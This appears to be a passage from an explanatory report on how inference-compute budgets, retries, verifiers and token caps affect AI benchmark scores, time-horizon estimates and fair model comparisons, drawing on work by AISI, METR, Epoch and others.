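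Resubmission raised scores on all five benchmarks. Averaged over the conditions with and without feedback, the gains ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The effect of feedback varied much more across benchmarks. Resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 16.0 and 12.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Gains were also somewhat larger with feedback on the other three benchmarks, but the effect of feedback on eventual success was not statistically significant on those three.

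Feedback seems to help mainly because a model that is told its answer is wrong keeps trying others. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. Successful runs on this benchmark took slightly more submissions with feedback than without it, as one would expect if feedback led to success in runs that would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

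Part of the gain may come from eliminating wrong answers, though it is unclear how much. Each "incorrect" rules out a candidate, so a model can work its way through the plausible answers. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent the crudest version of this, but a model can still do it to some extent when the answer is a small whole number. Reaching 90% of the total gain took 12 or 13 submissions on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with three on FrontierMath.

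Even the 9.3 points without feedback are more than a user would get, because the scoring credits the best submission in each run.

### Having the right answer and finding it

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of the model's attempts is correct. Selection means picking a correct attempt from those the model made. pass@k measures only coverage, and in 2021 Chen and colleagues found a large gap between coverage and the share of problems solved after selection. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers selected the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it passed on 44.5%.

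*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated sampling widely known as a way to spend inference compute. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one passing solution for 56%, more than the 43% that the best system of the time solved with a single attempt. The software projects' own tests could identify the passing solutions. MATH, a set of competition-style problems, had no such checker, so other methods had to select an answer from the samples. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised Llama-3-8B's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

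*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends reporting coverage, the accuracy of selection when a correct answer is available, and the accuracy of the final answer. Dividing final accuracy by coverage gives selection accuracy, which fell from about 49% to 42% on MATH. The extra 9,900 attempts mostly added correct answers that the selection method failed to pick.

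Under majority voting, which selects the model's most common answer, taking more samples can make the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote over a thousand attempts will almost always be wrong because, as Bay and Yearick point out, voting converges on the model's most common answer.

Using a checker, or verifier, to judge each answer only solves the problem if the checker rarely accepts wrong answers. In fifty attempts, the model with a 2% success rate produces on average one right answer and 49 wrong ones. A checker that is wrong 10% of the time will accept an average of 0.9 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones. An answer picked at random from those accepted will therefore be right about 15% of the time, even though the chance that at least one attempt is right is 64%. More attempts would not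 raise the 15%, because accepted right and wrong answers would increase in the same proportion.

According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of attempts times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. With fifty attempts and a rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points. Results at small budgets are therefore almost the same as with a perfect checker, while at large budgets the success rate stops rising. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites earlier work in which false acceptances made accuracy fall as the number of attempts grew.

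In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model generated 32 answers to each of a set of school-level arithmetic problems. The model was right 20.9% of the time on a single attempt.

| How the answer was selected from 32 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of its verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of its verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
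| Checker with 50% of its verdicts flipped | 21.1% |

A checker that is right 70% of the time did worse than no checker and a simple vote.

Better selection is possible, but it takes more compute. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined the verdicts of many unreliable models, giving more weight to the ones they estimated to be more accurate. With this method, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tasks, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that beating a simple vote can take 10 to 128 times as much compute per question, although they also trained a small model that kept nearly all of their method's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute for checking. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon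 Agentic Tasks* (2026), a further agent reads the parallel runs and writes one answer from what it finds. This method outperformed every other method in a comparison on six benchmarks. A token budget that leaves out the work of selecting or combining answers understates the compute used to produce the final answer.

Even a good checker makes mistakes, and large numbers of attempts expose them. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail the same solution on another. They also found an arithmetic problem whose answer key was wrong. Llama-3-70B never gave the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, but the weaker Llama-3-8B gave it at least three times and received credit.

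### When oracle feedback is a fair test

The condition for crediting a model's best submission applies to oracle feedback too: the people who would use the model need a comparable checker of their own. McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic for tasks with code execution, formal proofs or tool outputs that can confirm success, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. Somebody trying to break into a server knows when they have got in, so feedback in a cyber test gives the model nothing that a real attacker would lack. Likewise, a mathematician who has stated a theorem in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, can let a model try thousands of proofs and keep whichever one Lean accepts. (Not every proof can be put into that form.)

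On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, anyone who could tell the model whether its answer was correct would already have the answer. The score with feedback shows that the model can often reach the right answer when it is told which of its answers are wrong, but a person with a real question has no way to get that feedback.

Software lies between these cases. A developer can run the code, but a benchmark's hidden tests may catch problems that the developer's own tests miss. A model that learns whether it has passed the hidden tests therefore gets better information than it would in real use. A fairer evaluation would give the model feedback from the tests a developer would plausibly have and keep the hidden tests for the final score.

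The user must also be able to try again. On agent tasks, *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* does not choose among finished runs, because an agent's actions change its environment. In its parallel method, the model drafts two or four plans and carries out only the one it chooses. An attacker on a live network faces a similar limit, since a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders. A pass@50 from a simulation that resets after every run is therefore too optimistic for this attacker, though it may be about right for one who can practise on a copy of the target.

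When an evaluator doesn't know how an attacker could check a model's answers, it makes sense to report both coverage and the accuracy of the answer the model would return. If a model proposes a working laboratory procedure in one attempt out of fifty, an attacker with the equipment to test all fifty can find it, but an attacker without a laboratory has no good way to tell which one works.

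## Why longer tasks need larger budgets

A task that needs more tokens than the whole budget will stay unsolved however the evaluator divides that budget. AISI has found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. If every task has the same cap, agents will therefore run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. This affects the time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

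### How fast the token requirement grows

AISI compared the time a skilled person would take on a task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it, using 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks. The software results came from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber results from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Longer tasks tended to need more tokens, although individual tasks varied a lot around the trend. This seems to be because longer tasks contain more work. Wasteful runs are unlikely to explain it, since AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task.

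The trend is a power law,

N = a · t^b,

where N is the number of tokens, t is the human time, and a and b are constants. AISI estimates the exponent b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If b is 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs 10^0.7, or about five times as many.

AISI also gives examples in which an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. Token use rises much more steeply with task length in these examples than the exponent implies.

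| Change in human time | Tokens if b = 0.7 | Tokens if b = 1.0 | Tokens in AISI's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute to one hour (60×) | 18× | 60× | about 1,000× |
| One hour to a 40-hour week (40×) | 13× | 40× | about 1,000× |

To match the examples, b would have to be about 1.7 for tasks between a minute and an hour long, and about 1.9 for tasks between an hour and a week long. Even the most favourable reading, with 9,000 tokens for the one-minute task and 1 million for the one-hour task, gives a b of 1.15.

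AISI says the work behind the exponent is forthcoming. It apparently means *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, but the paper's abstract gives no exponent, so the discrepancy remains. Perhaps AISI's exponent describes how human time grows with tokens. The exponent for tokens would then be the reciprocal, 1.0 to 1.4, which is closer to the examples but still too low.

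AISI's test results fit the stated exponent better than they fit the examples. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its cyber suite has six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens per task. That would be surprising if even an hour-long task needed millions of tokens. An eight-hour task would need 2.4 million if a one-minute task needed 5,000 and the exponent were 1.

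The stated exponent could still be too low, because AISI could only include tasks that some agent had solved. The data therefore omit long tasks that need more tokens than any run allowed, but include long tasks that can be solved with unusually few tokens.

Two other studies found exponents not far from 1. *Think Fast* (2026) measured models' horizons in both human time and reasoning tokens. A tenfold increase in the time horizon corresponded to about 15 times as many tokens, an exponent of about 1.2. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens models used per correct answer on mathematical programming puzzles with the times of the fastest human solvers. Most of the exponents were below 1, including those of the strongest models. But this study counted only problems that a model solved fairly reliably, which may leave out those that take the most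 tokens.

### More work and better odds

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons why an agent might use more tokens. A larger task involves more work, just as a person paid by the hour costs twice as much for a job that takes twice as long. Spending more on the same task can also improve the chance of success, which Redwood calls inference scaling. Redwood expects an agent's costs to grow in proportion to task length at first, and further gains to become increasingly expensive near the limit of the model's ability.

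Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to succeed at a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale. The success rate on a single task therefore climbs steeply over a narrow range of budgets, so many short runs can't always replace a long one. A benchmark's overall success rate can still rise smoothly, because the climb comes at different budgets for different tasks.

### How a cap lowers a fitted time horizon

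To estimate a time horizon, evaluators test a model on tasks of many lengths and fit a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method at METR. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

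where p(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they solve. Tasks of similar length can also differ in how often an agent solves them, so a 50% horizon does not imply a 50% chance of success on each task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

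Suppose a model's true 50% horizon is 8 hours and it needs 1 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human. The evaluator tests it on equal numbers of tasks of four lengths and caps each run at 2.5 million tokens.

| Human time | Tokens needed | Success without a cap | Success with the cap | Curve fitted to the capped results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25M | 92% | 92% | 99% |
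| 1 hour | 1M | 82% | 82% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 4M | 62% | 0% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 16M | 38% | 0% | 0.2% |

The cap doesn't affect results at the two shorter task lengths, but it turns every success on the longer tasks into a failure. The fitted 50% horizon drops from 8 hours to about 1.4. The 80% horizon also drops, from about 70 minutes to 48, even though no run on a task of that length reached the cap. A logistic curve is smooth, so it can't stay at 82% for one-hour tasks and then fall to zero for four-hour ones. As a result, the fitted curve underestimates the model's success rate on the one-hour tasks.

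*How to game the METR plot* describes an example of this kind of distortion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of METR's tasks lasting one to two hours, but its fitted 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours. The token cap may not have caused those failures, but failures caused by a cap would affect the fit in the same way.

We can't tell from the fitted curve why success declines on longer tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that an agent whose risk of failure rises as it works through a task can have the same curve as one whose risk falls. A token cap could also cause this decline.

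### What happened to AISI's cyber horizons

AISI estimated time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks at several budgets. At the current frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The budget grew twentyfold and these horizons grew six- or sevenfold. If the cap had been the only limit on the models, the horizons would have grown twentyfold with an exponent of 1, and even more with a lower exponent. Some of the remaining failures therefore probably reflect the models' own limits.

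The budget also changes how fast the models appear to improve. Newer models can do longer tasks, so they lose more when the cap stays the same. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. (This doesn't by itself mean that higher spending is driving progress, and Redwood Research found no rise in cost relative to human labour at models' 50% horizons.)

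For comparison, AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, using the 2.5-million-token cap. Leaving out any single model kept that estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, revised many of the existing ones and moved to new testing software. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes the trend about 26% steeper. METR attributes most of the changes in individual models' horizons to the changes in tasks and to random variation.

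The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others. When AISI published its earlier estimate, the longest task in its suite was 12 hours long, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also had few human timings for its six longest tasks. The 60% figure depends partly on these long horizons. The increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better supported, because both values fall well within the range of task lengths.

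AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap in its trend estimates because, without it, the best models solve nearly every task, and there is no task length at which success drops to 80%. Even with the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. For larger budgets, AISI uses a penalised fit, which discourages extreme curves and so gives a finite estimate even when the data barely determine one.

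Keeping the budget cap fixed makes models comparable at that budget, but the resulting trend can understate how quickly the capabilities available to attackers with larger budgets are growing. Longer tasks would let AISI raise the cap and still see models fail.

### Tasks that take days or weeks

AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In later tests with up to 100 million tokens, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

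The 30 million tokens are also twelve times the budget Mythos Preview had when it solved separate cyber tasks that take humans 8 to 12 hours. Human time is therefore only a rough guide to how many tokens a task will need, and AISI expects the minimum number may change as models improve.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, uses much larger budgets. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of them hidden. Epoch's original experiments allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for all but the large programs. AISI reports that a recent model used as many as 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Epoch's current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

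Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. The best model-written versions pass 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to do the same work. It also says that many software benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, even when the work would take a person weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at about 4% of its eventual cost.

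*MirrorCode* shows that a very large budget can be useful, but its human times are too uncertain to help much in estimating the exponent. Models may also remember some of the original programs from training. Epoch found that models succeeded on programs that showed no sign of memorisation in its test and failed on some that did, which suggests that memorisation isn't the main reason for the successes, though it may have contributed.

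### When more tokens change little

In some software tests, a larger budget has made little difference. In February 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested whether scaffolds made by model developers gave longer horizons than METR's own. He initially allowed Claude Opus 4.5 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. Opus 4.5 had not clearly plateaued with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, so he repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

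This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's findings. AISI's comparison started at 2.5 million tokens and Jurkovic's at 8 million, so some of AISI's gains may have come below the range he tested. He also used different tasks and an older model than those at AISI's current frontier. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levelled off at some token count for models from every release period it studied, but that the largest useful budget grew over time. A cap that is more than enough for one generation of models may therefore be too low for the next.

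METR now makes six independent runs per task, each with a token and time limit, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. The limit can differ between models, as it did for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Kwa and colleagues had likewise set limits high enough for success rates to plateau. This approach avoids penalising a model that needs more tokens than its predecessors, but METR acknowledged in July 2026 that a score at the plateau isn't well defined if performance never levels off. METR's current task suite also can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so if a larger budget let a model complete much longer tasks, METR would need new tasks to measure the gain.

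## Equal-compute comparisons

Giving each model its own token limit, as METR does, makes sense when the aim is to measure how well each model performs once extra tokens stop helping. It is less suitable for deciding which model is better, because a model with more tokens has more chances to succeed.

Scores tend to rise with inference compute, and evaluators often test systems with different amounts of it. So when the system given more compute scores higher, some or all of the difference may come from the extra compute. The extra compute doesn't explain the difference if both systems have reached a plateau, as every model had on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens. It is often hard to check whether systems were given different amounts, since most of the published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined gave no token limit. To find out whether compute explains a difference in scores, evaluators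 have to compare the systems at equal compute.

### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for programming agents in *AI Agents That Matter*. They reran three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, on 164 short programming problems. All three run the code a model writes. If the code fails the example tests, they debug it, explore alternatives or have the model reflect on the failure before it tries again.

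The researchers compared three agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, with much simpler methods. One of these, "warming", asks the model again after a failure, up to five times, gradually raising the temperature so that the answers vary more. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Another simple method, which started with a cheap model and moved to a more expensive one after each failure, was more accurate than one version of LDB at less than half the cost.

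The papers that introduced these agents credited the agents' gains to planning, debugging and reflection. Kapoor and colleagues showed that repeated attempts could account for the gains on this benchmark, though they say the more elaborate methods may help on harder problems. They conclude that evaluators should control for cost even if they only care about finding good designs, because retrying alone can raise accuracy. For example, the accuracy of DeepMind's AlphaCode rose from nearly 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries, and to over 30% with a million.

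The same question arises when many agents work together. Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent teams held the number of agents at 100. This also equalises token use only if an agent in a team uses about as many tokens as an agent working alone, but cooperating agents also use tokens to read each other's messages.

### When the ranking depends on the budget

Even with equal budgets, the result can depend on which budget the evaluator picks. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) compared three ways of giving a model access to a long history. The long-context method puts as much of the history into the prompt as the budget allows. The retrieval method uses a keyword search to pick the most relevant passages. MIRIX, a memory system made of several cooperating agents, stores and retrieves information in a more elaborate way.

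One of their tasks was to sort customers' banking questions into 77 categories, using labelled examples from a history of about 100,000 tokens. All three methods used GPT-4.1-mini, with these results:

| Tokens processed | Long context | Retrieval | MIRIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 4,000 | 74% | 83% | 52% |
| about 40,000 | 90% | 89% | 65% |
| about 104,000 | 93% | 88% | 67% |

With 4,000 tokens, the long-context method must discard most of the examples, while retrieval can pick those that resemble the new question. With 104,000 tokens, the long-context method includes every example. Retrieval stops improving beyond 40,000 tokens, which Hu and colleagues attribute to irrelevant passages.

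The test had only 100 questions, so the lead at either end could be chance. If we treat the results as independent samples, the 9-point gap is about 1.6 standard errors and the 5-point gap about 1.2. The long-context method's rise from 74% to 93% is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Retrieval and long context did not swap ranks on the experiment's other task, summarising 30 books. All three methods scored below 20 until they had enough tokens for the whole book, and then all scored between 38 and 40.

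A made-up example shows why the choice of budget matters. Two systems attempt the same tasks at three levels of compute per task.

| Spending per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 20% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $100 | 55% | 75% |

An evaluator who matches the budgets of systems A and B at $1 finds A ahead by 20 points. At $10 they tie, and at $100 B leads by 20. All three comparisons are fair in that neither system could outspend the other, but the result depends on the budget chosen. If newer models improve mostly at large budgets, a small matched budget will systematically understate their lead.

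It is better to test both systems across the same range of budgets and publish both curves. A reader who plans to spend $1 can then choose A, and one worried about an attacker with $100 can look at B. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends in capability and safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute, and says that the frameworks developers use to manage dangerous capabilities should also account for realistic use of large amounts of compute.

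The systems also have to attempt the same tasks at every budget. *BudgetBench* (2026) tested four ways of giving a model its history, with limits of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Its software rejected 878 of the 1,500 planned full-history prompts because they were over the limit. Only the shorter, easier histories remained, so the full-history method appeared to do very well. *BudgetBench* warns against comparing those scores with the others. If an evaluator leaves out the tasks that a system can't fit into the budget, the cap makes that system look better instead of worse.

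### What should be equal

GPT-5.5 could beat GPT-5.4 in a comparison at equal tokens but lose at equal cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* claims that the newer model scored higher than GPT-5.4 on three coding evaluations while using fewer tokens. If so, matching the token budgets would not remove its lead, and might widen it. But according to SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If it used 40% fewer input and output tokens, it would still cost 20% more than GPT-5.4, and it would be cheaper only if it used less than half as many.

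There are four common candidates for the quantity to hold equal, and all of them have problems.

| Unit | What it captures | Main defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | How much text the model processes | A token takes more computation in a larger model, and evaluators count cached tokens differently |
| Dollars | What a user pays | Prices change, and they include discounts and the provider's margin |
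| Wall-clock time | How long a user waits | It depends on the hardware, the load on the servers and how many agents run in parallel |
| Floating-point operations | The amount of arithmetic | Outsiders usually can't calculate it for proprietary models |

Equal token budgets can give models very different amounts of compute. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two floating-point operations per token for each parameter it uses. With the same token budget, a model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore gets about ten times as much compute as one that uses 10 billion.

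Token counts don't measure cost reliably, even within one model. Hu and colleagues estimated what their methods cost per question with GPT-4o-mini. On the classification tasks, retrieval used about 40,000 input tokens and cost $0.006. The long-context method used about 103,000, over two and a half times as many, but cost only $0.008. Successive questions shared the same history, so the provider charged half price for the cached tokens.

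Whether dollars are the right unit depends on the question. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish researchers, who want to know why one model is better than another, from developers, who are choosing a model for a product. Dollars are a poor unit for researchers because prices fall over time and large providers can charge less. Developers need to know the price, and technical substitutes for it can mislead them. For example, Mistral used the number of active parameters to represent cost when it advertised a new model in 2024. By that measure, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it.

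Wall-clock time matters most when there is a deadline. An attacker may have only a few hours before someone notices the intrusion. But a time limit alone doesn't control for compute, because ten agents working in parallel for an hour use about ten times as much compute as one agent.

Some studies match methods on a cruder measure, such as the number of passages each retrieves. In *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026), two methods that could each retrieve 20 items read 496 and 826 tokens per question, because one discarded some of its items.

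### What the budget should include

The evaluator also has to decide which compute to count. *Memory Tax* (2026) separates the tokens that a memory system uses to answer questions from those it uses to build and maintain its memory. On 100 questions about long chat histories, a trained memory system called Memory-R2 used 0.23 million tokens to answer, while a simple retrieval method used 0.27 million. But Memory-R2 had already used about 168 million tokens to build and maintain its memory. Its accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the retrieval method.

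This test used only one question per history. At these rates, Memory-R2 uses about 1.7 million tokens to build the memory once for each history, then about 400 fewer tokens per question, so it would need roughly 4,000 questions about each history to offset that initial use.

Preparation can pay off much sooner. Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to find shorter prompts for a question-answering task, which cut the running cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama 3 70B at similar accuracy. After about 1,350 tasks, these savings had covered the cost of the search. An evaluator who counts only the running cost ignores this investment, and one who charges all of it to a short test exaggerates it. (Fine-tuning before the test raises the same issue, and a fair comparison gives each system a comparable amount.)

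Equal caps also don't guarantee equal compute use, because many runs stop well before the cap. Evaluators can match the cap on each task, or match total compute and let each system use more of it on the tasks that are difficult for it. METR notes that the two rules can produce different performance curves. The second rewards a system for recognising which tasks deserve more compute, which is useful in practice but is a different ability from solving them.

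### Turning two curves into one number

Curves are harder to report than single scores. In July 2026, METR reviewed several ways to summarise curves but didn't recommend any of them for general use. Let s_A(x) be an agent's score after spending x, and s_H(x) the score a human would reach after spending the same amount.

The most common summary is s_A(x̄), the score at a chosen compute budget x̄. It works well if the curve flattens early. Otherwise, which system leads can depend on the choice of x̄, as in the example above.

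The second option fixes a target score s̄ and finds the smallest budget that reaches it. In the example, A reaches 40% for $1. If B's curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale between the points in the table, B needs about $4.60. For a target of 70%, B needs about $63, while A doesn't reach it at any budget in the table. So this measure depends on the target, much as the first depends on the budget. It is most informative when newer models reach the same scores for less money. It misses cases where a newer model does things that the older one couldn't do at any realistic price.

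METR's third measure, the expenditure horizon, compares the agent with a person. It is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money:

sup {x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}.

This assumes that agents outperform people on small budgets but fall behind on large ones, which METR thinks is true of most current tasks. If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon. If the curves are nearly parallel where they meet, a small error in either one can move the crossing point a long way.

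A horizon of $3,000 doesn't mean that the agent saves $3,000. At the crossing point, a person would achieve the same result for the same money, so the saving there is zero. METR defines the saving separately, as the largest gap between what a person would charge for the agent's result and what the agent has spent:

max over x of [s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x].

If an agent spends $1,000 on an improvement that would cost $2,500 to get from a person, it saves $1,500. The saving approaches the horizon only when the agent makes nearly all its progress at the very start.

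### The NanoGPT test

METR tried the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements, which added up to a 9.8% speed-up, had taken about 140 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record. The model's estimates were lower than the contributors' own, and after METR corrected for this, they came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

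It then ran six models for up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. The budget included GPU time for experiments, which made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a token budget would have left out most of the spending.

The raw results overstated the agents' progress, because training times vary by chance and each agent kept its best result. When METR repeated the measurements, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

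These figures depend heavily on the estimate for human work, so METR recalculated them with two other estimates. The speed-ups in brackets are each horizon divided by the assumed cost of a 1% speed-up, because the agent and the human have made equal progress at the horizon.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 (0.12%) | $160 (0.16%) |
| $2,500 | $3,300 (1.3%) | $2,300 (0.9%) |
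| $10,000 | $14,400 (1.4%) | $9,400 (0.9%) |

Raising the human cost from $2,500 to $10,000 multiplies both horizons by more than four, but the agents' progress at the crossing point barely changes because both have almost stopped improving by then. Lowering the cost to $1,000 changes progress much more, because people then overtake the agents almost immediately. It also puts GPT-5.5 slightly ahead, so the ranking of these two models depends on an uncertain estimate of how long the work took people. The $14,400 figure is above the $10,000 limit on a run, so it is extrapolated from the curve.

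METR's headline horizons also count changes that the contest's maintainer would have rejected, for example because they were tuned too closely to the finishing line. He would have accepted changes worth roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. If those shares held throughout the runs, the horizons would be at most about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

In the other direction, METR thinks its scaffold was wasteful, because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and ran many unnecessary experiments. But it doesn't expect a better scaffold to change the horizons dramatically, because cheaper runs would still flatten out at about the same speed-up. The starting record also included some improvements made by AI, which left less for the agents to find. For comparison, METR estimates the human effort in the whole contest at about $250,000. The test gives a rough idea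 of what these agents could do alone but doesn't measure how much they might help a person.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's context-management features. The foundation published both scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't represent progress over time.

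The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, since the standard scaffold doesn't depend on the provider. But a common scaffold is no more neutral than a common budget, because it may suit one model better than another. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a user with OpenAI's software could get from the model. To compare it with a rival's score, an evaluator would have to run the rival with its own developer's software and spend as much on it. We also can't tell from the two percentages how much of the difference comes from compute. Better context management may let a model make better use of its tokens, and it may also lead the model to use more of them.

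On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within the fixed budget and reportedly five across all attempts. The second figure measures coverage, so it matters to someone who can run all the attempts and check the proofs. But a rival that solved three problems within the fixed budget would have beaten GPT-6 Astra at that budget, regardless of how many more GPT-6 Astra solved with further attempts.

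### Are longer time horizons just more expensive?

The same problem affects comparisons between generations of models. If each new model has a longer time horizon but also costs more to run, higher spending could explain part of the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord and researchers at Redwood Research disagree about how important this is.

Ord looked at the cost of an agent per hour of human work. If running a model costs $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10. He took his data from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results, which shows how each model's time horizon grows with spending. He could not use METR's total spending because METR often keeps a model running long after it has stopped improving.

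On each curve, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he called the sweet spot. The hourly cost at this point ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. Beyond the sweet spot, cost rises faster than task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the tasks became less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than the engineer.

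The models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, both at the sweet spot and where the curve had nearly flattened. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best performance is rising and that the most impressive horizons will be uneconomical when models first reach them.

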